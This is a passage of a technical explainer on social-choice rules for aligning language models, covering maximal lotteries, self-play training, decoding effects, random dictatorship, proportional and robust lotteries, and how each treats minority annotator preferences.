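Training methods without an explicit penalty can leave a minority some probability because developers stop them early. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, a method for finding the unpenalised von Neumann winner. SPPO approximates a rule that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η·P(y ≻ π)) in every round, where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

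At 60/40, each round multiplies the odds of a to b by exp(0.1·η). After T rounds, the result equals the penalised equilibrium with τ = 1/(η·T), so a developer who trains for longer to improve quality is also, in effect, weakening the penalty. If η is 10 and the model starts with equal odds, b's probability is 27% after one round, 12% after two and about 0.005% after ten.

When preferences form a cycle, the current policy may not settle. Munos and colleagues note that with standard methods of this kind, the average of all past policies converges, but the latest one can keep circling the equilibrium. A faction's share then depends on when training stops. Their own algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training against a blend of the current policy and the reference. For an idealised model, they prove that the policy's divergence from the penalised equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²·(T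 + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds under this bound when τ is 0.1 and 8 million when τ is 0.01. Actual training may converge much faster, but equilibria closer to the maximal lottery, which require a smaller τ, are harder to reach.

### Decoding

After training, the developer must choose how the model generates each token, which is a word or part of one. Sampling with a temperature setting raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely token. At zero, the model always outputs the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

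Suppose each answer is a single token:

| Temperature | b in a 60/40 mixture | b in the lottery 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | c in the same lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding thus removes the randomisation that makes a maximal lottery unbeatable. With two answers and equal reference odds, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as halving τ. A user who changes the temperature therefore changes the minority's share without retraining the model.

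Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90%. In the earlier cycle with factions of 49%, 26% and 25%, the lottery gives a 0.50, b 0.02 and c 0.48. Responses a and c together exceed 90%, so b, the favourite of 26% of annotators, is never sampled.

With longer answers, low temperatures favour whichever answer has the most standard wording. Suppose the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, split evenly between four opening words, and the minority's answer 40% of the time, always with the same opening word. Greedy decoding then always gives the minority's answer, because its opening word has a probability of 40% and the others have 15% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the minority's answer appears 64% of the time.

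### Measurements of trained models

Researchers usually evaluate NLHF-type training by how often the trained model beats another model. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO raised one version of Mistral-7B to a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo. In a text-summarisation test by Munos and colleagues, a large language model judge preferred the trained models to their starting point in 94% to 99% of comparisons.

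These results indicate better answers, but they are little evidence about minorities, because a single judge has no factions. A model can also raise its win rate by giving less varied answers. If annotators split 60/40 in favor of a over b, a model that always answers a wins 55% of comparisons against one that answers a and b equally often, while a model that matches the vote wins only 51%.

Xiao and colleagues measured how closely a model's odds between two responses followed the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B with β set to 1, the average divergence was 2.23 under standard RLHF and 1.57 under their modified method, where zero would be a perfect match. The modified method also made answers more than twice as long on average and lowered the model's measured entropy from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match didn't bring more varied output. The comparison is with a reward model, so it can't show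 whether any group of annotators got its share.

Small artificial tests give more direct measurements. In their colour experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues recorded the mixture of answers after self-play, but with only three answers and no penalty. Lamerton and colleagues checked whether EGGROLL-IPO converges on longer sequences, in addition to their test with cycles, again under controlled conditions. Such tests show that an optimiser can approach a known lottery.

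To measure how often a deployed model gives a minority's preferred answer, researchers would need to ask it the same contested question many times at its normal temperature, sort the answers by content and compare their frequencies with the annotators' rankings. They would also need the reference policy's frequencies, because if b appeared in 12% of answers, the reference policy could have given it 50% with a τ of 0.05 in training, or 27% with a τ of 0.1.

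## Rules that guarantee minority groups a share, and what they cost

When annotators split 60/40 between responses a and b, a is the Condorcet winner. A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner gives b zero probability, so it cannot also give every faction's favourite some probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that this conflict remains even if the rule only has to give each response a probability of at least some positive fraction, such as a thousandth, of the share of annotators who rank it first.

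One way to measure the downside of such a guarantee is by the comparisons the model loses. Suppose a majority with share α prefers a, and the model answers in proportion to the vote. Against a model that always answers a, its expected margin is −(1 − α)(2α − 1). This is −0.08 at 60/40 and close to zero when the split is nearly even or the minority is tiny. The loss is largest at 75/25, where the margin is −0.125 and annotators prefer the model that always answers a in about 56% of comparisons. With two responses, proportional answers therefore lower the win rate by at most about six percentage points, which people who think a permanent minority deserves a share may find acceptable.

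### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship returns the favourite response of a randomly drawn annotator, so each response's probability equals the share of annotators who rank it first. With more than two responses, it can serve every faction worse than a compromise would. In the earlier college-advice example, faction A (60%) ranks the responses a, m, d, b, and faction B (40%) ranks them b, m, d, a. Members of A get their first choice 60% of the time and their last choice 40% of the time, for an average rank of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For members of B, the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. Both factions rank m second, so both do better if the model always answers m, as it would under Borda-like averaging.

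However, average rank doesn't measure how much people value each option. If everyone values their favourite at 1, their last choice at 0 and the compromise m at v, random dictatorship has an expected value of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both factions prefer m if v is above 0.6, and both prefer random dictatorship if v is below 0.4. If v is between 0.4 and 0.6, the larger faction, A, prefers random dictatorship and B prefers m.

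Random dictatorship also requires no minimum level of support. If one annotator in a hundred ranks a dangerous answer first, the model gives that answer 1% of the time. A maximal lottery gives that answer zero probability if the other 99 rank it below every safe answer. A developer could remove unacceptable answers before the draw, but somebody would then have to decide which minority views are unacceptable.

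### What each rule keeps and gives up

Both rules satisfy population consistency, which means that if two groups of annotators would each choose the same lottery, the merged group chooses it too. They differ on composition consistency, which concerns the variants described earlier. It requires that responses every annotator ranks next to each other count as one option, and that a separate vote divide that option's probability between the responses.

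Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses a, b, b′, 10% rank them b, b′, a, and 30% rank them b′, b, a. Random dictatorship chooses b with probability 10% and b′ with probability 30%. In a vote between just those two, 70% prefer b, so composition consistency would divide the same 40% into 28% for b and 12% for b′. Random dictatorship therefore violates composition consistency, but it is debatable whether that is a fault. The 40% who rank b or b′ first get to choose the wording under random dictatorship, while composition consistency would give most of that choice to the 60% who rank a first.

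Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both kinds of consistency, given a few technical conditions and an unlimited supply of possible responses. This extends an earlier theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig to finite electorates. A rule that guarantees minorities a share must therefore lack at least one kind of consistency.

One argument for random dictatorship is that it is strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can ever get a better expected result by misreporting their ranking. An annotator's ranking matters only if the rule draws that annotator, and then a lie can only replace their favourite with something they like less. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that treats annotators alike and always picks the option everyone ranks first when there is one.

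Groups can gain by lying about their rankings under a maximal lottery. In the 45/35/20 cycle, faction B ranks the responses b, c, a, and the lottery gives b a probability of 0.10, c 0.30 and a 0.60. If all of B's members claim to rank c first and b second, c beats both rivals by 55 to 45 and gets all the probability. Suppose B's members value b at 1, a at 0 and c at v. Lying changes their expected value from 0.1 + 0.3v to v, so they gain if v is above about 0.14.

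| Property | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks a Condorcet winner | Yes | No |
| Gives every annotator's favourite some probability | No | Yes |
| Population consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Composition consistency | Yes | No |
| Strategyproofness | No | Yes |
| Ranking a response higher never lowers its probability | No | Yes |
| Needs only pairwise votes | Yes | No |

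### Estimating first choices from pairwise votes

Developers usually have only pairwise votes, and these don't determine how many annotators rank each response first. Compare the two factions in the college-advice example with a different population:

| Original population | Different population |
|---|---|
| 60% rank a, m, d, b | 40% rank a, b, m, d |
| 40% rank b, m, d, a | 40% rank m, d, b, a |
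| | 20% rank a, m, d, b |

The two populations have identical vote shares on all six pairs. For example, 60% prefer a to m and 60% prefer m to b in both. But random dictatorship would return b 40% of the time in the original population, where 40% rank b first, and never in the other, where nobody does. So no method that uses only pairwise vote shares can reproduce random dictatorship.

More information from each annotator would help. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of annotator types, if preferences have a fairly simple structure. In another model, asking annotators to pick the best of three responses is nearly enough. With a short, fixed list, a developer could also ask people for their favourite.

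*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead works out what the pairwise votes rule out. Let u(y) be the smallest fraction of annotators who prefer y in any of its contests. People who rank y first vote for it in every contest, so their share can't exceed u(y). The proposed rule gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit:

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

With two responses and a 60/40 split, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule matches the vote. It is also exactly proportional in the 45/35/20 cycle, where a's worst result is 45%, against c; b's is 35%, against a; and c's is 20%, against b. These limits add up to 1, so each faction's true share must equal its limit.

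In the college-advice example, the limits are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b, 0.4 for m and 0 for d. They add up to 1.4, and the rule gives 43% of the probability to a and 29% each to b and m. It's impossible to tell from the votes whether the 40% want b or m, so both get some probability, and b ends up with about 71% of its true share. In general, every response gets at least its share divided by the sum of the limits. A developer can compute that sum from the votes to see how strong the guarantee is for a particular prompt. The guarantee can be very weak on a long list. With n responses, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every response more than 2/n of its share in every population, which is 20% for ten responses.

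Near-copies are a more serious problem for language models. At 60/40, suppose we add b′, a reworded version of b, and half of the annotators prefer each wording. Both versions have a limit of 0.4, so together they get 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and the minority's answer now appears more often than the majority's. If a had two versions instead, they would together get 71%. A maximal lottery would still give b and b′ zero probability. Whoever generates the candidate responses controls how many versions of each answer are on the list, so they can easily distort the proportional rule's results, by accident or on purpose.

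The rule limits what a group can gain by lying. A group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most (w + 1)/2, or to at most 1/2 if neither w nor the favourite's limit exceeds 1/2.

A developer can also move gradually back towards majority rule by multiplying each u(y) by exp(β·u(y)) before rescaling. With a 60/40 split, b's probability falls from 40% at β = 0 to 35% at β = 1 and 8% at β = 10. In the limit of large β, the rule always picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, as the leader does in Pásztor and colleagues' game.

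The researchers tested the rule on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 trials. They scored proportionality as the lowest ratio, across films, of a film's probability to the share of people who rank it first. RLHF and NLHF both scored 0, and won about 78% and 77% of comparisons with a film picked uniformly at random. With β at 0, the proportional rule scored 0.49 and won 60%, a much larger loss of win rate than the two-response case would suggest. The limits averaged 0.19 per film. The researchers consider this reasonably tight, but it is nearly four times the average true share, which must be 0.05 for 20 films.

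A second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to compare the rule with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a version of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. For invented preferences over ten colours, the rule scored 0.09 with β at 0, its most proportional setting, and won 62% of comparisons with the original model, while DPO scored 0 and won 86%. A score of 0.09 means that the worst-served colour got less than a tenth of its share. On ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups that wanted different styles of answer, the rule scored 0.50 and DPO 0.38, and both won about 84% of comparisons. When the groups differed in expertise instead, the scores were 0.14 and 0.13. The scores on ordinary prompts are noisy because GPT-4.1 also sorted the answers by group.

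### Ensembles of reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward of RLHF with several weighted reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score the first response higher have a total weight equal to the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 60/40 between responses a and b, for example, one function with weight 0.6 could score a higher and another with weight 0.4 could score b higher. The developer trains a model on each function and, for each request, picks a model at random with probability equal to its function's weight. Alternatively, the system can show users all the answers or let them choose a model.

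Drawing from an ensemble of every annotator's own reward function would amount to random dictatorship, but developers can't recover those functions from pairwise votes. A calibrated ensemble may not give a minority's favourite its share. In the college-advice example, an ensemble that copies the different population is perfectly calibrated to the original one, yet none of its functions ranks b first. b can get anything from 0% to 40%, depending on which calibrated ensemble training produces. The paper acknowledges that calibration doesn't extend to first choices among several responses.

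An ensemble of on the order of 1/ε functions is enough for an average squared error of ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so the researchers build an approximate one. They train one reward model, then train each further model on the remaining errors, and readjust the weights after each addition.

They also show how to remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, but this could also remove a small minority's function. A function counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with randomly chosen annotators exceeds β times the best possible function's rate, plus an allowance for calibration error. Suppose the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, and a united 10% faction opposes a united 90% on every contested pair. On those pairs, the minority's function disagrees with 90% of annotators and the majority's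 with 10%, a ratio of 9. With β at 5, the procedure would delete the minority's function. In a 60/40 split, the ratio is only 1.5, so the function would stay.

The experiments used four datasets and ensembles of up to eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B. The baseline was the lowest error a single reward function could achieve by always siding with the majority, which is 0.4² = 0.16 on a 60/40 pair. Ensembles of two to four models beat this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

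That test is easy to pass on some of the datasets. An ensemble of two exactly opposite reward functions, each with a weight of one half, predicts an even split on every pair. If the majority's share is q, the ensemble's squared error is (q − 1/2)², compared with (1 − q)² for the baseline. The baseline's error is larger by 3/4 − q, so this uninformative ensemble has the lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, two datasets of human votes on model answers. The result means more for Reddit TL;DR, a set of human judgments of summaries with an average majority of 84%. The fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, averaged 76%, but its votes came from models.

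### Robust lotteries

Proportional methods try to infer how many people want each response. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* instead assumes that developers know which group each vote came from but not how much weight each group should have. Let W be the set of weightings they consider plausible. For weights w, let M_w be the matrix of weighted average margins. A robust lottery is a distribution p that maximises its worst expected margin,

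V(p) = minimum of p·M_w·q over all w in W and all opposing lotteries q.

If W contains a single weighting, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. With more weightings, there may be no distribution that at least ties with every alternative under all of them, and the worst margin is then negative.

Suppose there are K united groups with different favourites, and W contains every possible weighting of them. If all the weight is on a group whose favourite is f, the hardest opponent is a model that always answers f. The lottery ties with this model when the lottery returns f and loses otherwise, so its margin is −(1 − p(f)). Any other weighting averages the groups' margins, so it can't be worse than putting all the weight on the group with the worst margin. V(p) therefore depends only on the lowest probability given to any group's favourite, and the best choice is to give each of the K favourites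 probability 1/K.

Factions of 49%, 49% and 2% would each see their favourite a third of the time. A compromise response gets no probability, even if every group likes it almost as much as its own favourite, because any probability given to it has to come from the favourites. The guarantee is also weak. With three groups, the worst margin is −2/3, so the least satisfied group could prefer some alternative in five out of six comparisons.

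Splitting A into two subgroups that both favour a doesn't change the result, which avoids one problem with weighting groups equally. But if one subgroup prefers a reworded version, a′, then a, a′ and b get a third each, down from one half for b. The paper proves that adding a variant has no such effect if the original does at least as well as the variant against every response. That condition fails here because a′ beats a in one subgroup.

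A method that used utilities could treat the compromise better. *MaxMin-RLHF* learns a separate reward function for each group and maximises the outcome for the worst-off group. If each faction values its own favourite at 1, the compromise m at 0.7 and the other faction's favourite at 0, always answering m gives everyone 0.7. An even mixture of a and b, which the robust lottery picks, gives each faction only 0.5 on average. However, comparing rewards across groups is difficult because the votes don't fix a common scale for them.

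Developers usually know something about the groups' weights. Suppose faction A's weight is between 0.45 and 0.65, and a and b are the only responses. The margin of a over b is then between −0.1 and 0.3. If the lottery picks a with probability p, its worst margin is −0.3(1 − p) against a, when A's weight is 0.65, and −0.1p against b, when A's weight is 0.45. These are equal at p = 0.75, so the robust lottery picks a with probability 0.75 and b with probability 0.25.

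In general, b's probability is the fraction of the interval that lies below one half. If the estimated split is 60/40, it depends on the allowed error as follows:

| Allowed error in A's weight | Range of A's weight | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 to 1 | 38% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% |

If A's weight is certain to exceed one half, b gets zero, as it does under the ordinary maximal lottery. More generally, the paper proves that a response that wins every contest under all plausible weightings gets all the probability. The minority's share therefore comes from uncertainty about which group is the majority, and more data can eliminate that share. The paper suggests setting the allowed error based on the number of people sampled. With two groups and 95% confidence, its formula gives an error of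 0.13 for 1,000 people, so b gets about 12%. Beyond about 1,700 people, b gets nothing. A developer who wants to protect a known minority would have to choose a wide range of weights for moral reasons, regardless of the data.

### Robust lotteries on real votes

The experiments computed lotteries over chatbots, not over responses to one prompt. In the LMArena data, the researchers grouped votes by prompt language and kept 23 models. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the fully robust lottery, which allowed every weighting of the four languages, divided its probability among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

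As the allowed range of weights grew, the worst-served language's win rate on held-out votes improved, and the best-served groups lost a little. The gap between win rates on the fitting votes and the held-out votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2. A maximal lottery can settle on one model because of a narrow lead that is partly chance, and mixing several models reduces this problem.

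The evidence that languages disagree is weaker. For the five most divided pairs of models, the paper reports a 42% to 47% chance that two randomly drawn votes come from languages whose majorities favour opposite models. That is close to the maximum possible, 50%, but some of the majorities rest on very few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Opus 4 in Chinese, Polish and Russian on 5, 17 and 10 votes, and lost in English on 54. If all four results for a pair were coin tosses, English would disagree with all three other languages one time in eight. With 253 pairs to choose from, some of these five could easily rank among the most divided by chance.

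The same methods went on to three other datasets:

| Dataset | Groups | Votes in largest group | Votes in smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Language | 26,172 | 2,565 |
| HUMAINE | Ethnic group | 14,266 | 1,392 |
| HUMAINE | Political affiliation | 3,740 | 2,826 |
| Search Arena | Language | 12,849 | 637 |
| Search Arena | Purpose of the search | 4,269 | 2,348 |
| Open LLM | Benchmark | 226,540 | 19,303 |

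HUMAINE records people's preferences between chatbots together with their demographics, so it comes closest to testing groups of annotators. The paper reports the same pattern there, with better results for the worst-served groups and slightly worse results for the best-served ones. In the Open LLM data, the "groups" are benchmarks such as MMLU, and one model beats another on a question if only the first answers it correctly, so the data contain no opinions. None of these tests measures whether a minority's favourite answer to a contested prompt would appear more often.

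### Mixing a maximal lottery with another rule

A developer could choose between rules at random. If the model follows random dictatorship a fifth of the time and the maximal lottery otherwise, the probability of each faction's favourite answer is at least a fifth of that faction's share of annotators. When 60% of annotators prefer a and 40% prefer b, the model answers b 8% of the time, and the mixture's margin against always answering a is only −0.016.

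Mixing rules can also reduce distortion in spatial models of voting, where voters and candidates are points in a space and voters rank candidates by distance. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of voters' average distance from its choice to their average distance from the best candidate. No deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3, and neither random dictatorship nor a maximal lottery does better on its own. Moses Charikar and colleagues reached about 2.753 in 2024 by combining a maximal lottery with a more complicated rule. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) lowered this to 2.5, and concurrent work by Frank reached the same figure for the same rule.

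Ye's rule draws from a maximal lottery half the time and from a "veto lottery" the other half. In the veto lottery, each candidate starts with a score equal to its share of first-place rankings. Every voter then continuously lowers the score of the candidate they like least among those whose scores are still positive. A candidate's probability is proportional to its average score over the whole process. If there are two responses, a and b, and a majority share α of voters prefers a, those voters lower b's score at rate α, so b's score reaches zero at time (1 − α)/α. The veto lottery therefore gives b a probability of (1 − α)²/α, and the combined rule gives it half of that.

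The two-response case also shows why mixing helps. At 50.1/49.9, the maximal lottery always returns a. In the worst case, A's members are halfway between a and b, and B's members are exactly at b, so a is about three times as far from the average voter as b. Random dictatorship does well here but badly against a large majority, because it sometimes returns a response that is far from almost everyone:

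| Split | Maximal lottery: b, distortion | Random dictatorship: b, distortion | Ye's rule: b, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1/49.9 | 0%, 2.99 | 49.9%, 2.00 | 25%, 2.50 |
| 60/40 | 0%, 2.33 | 40%, 2.20 | 13%, 2.16 |
| 90/10 | 0%, 1.22 | 10%, 2.80 | 0.6%, 1.22 |

The general proof uses the same complementarity. Let r be the share of voters who rank some much worse candidate above a better one. Up to a common factor, the maximal lottery's excess cost is at most the smaller of r and 1/2, while the veto lottery's is at most r². The veto lottery is better when voters broadly agree, and the maximal lottery's cap of 1/2 helps when they don't. The average of the two bounds never exceeds 3r/4, which gives a distortion of 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.5. Ye also proves that changing the mixture's proportions or the weights on different stages of the veto process can't lower it.

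Every response that somebody ranks first gets some probability under this rule, because its score starts above zero. The guarantee is far from proportional, though. A 10% minority's favourite gets only 0.56%, about an eighteenth of the group's share, and a compromise that nobody ranks first gets nothing from the veto half. The rule also needs each annotator's ranking, to find their favourite and their least favourite remaining response. Rules that use only pairwise vote shares can't guarantee a distortion below 3 in these models, so a developer with ordinary preference labels couldn't get the improvement.
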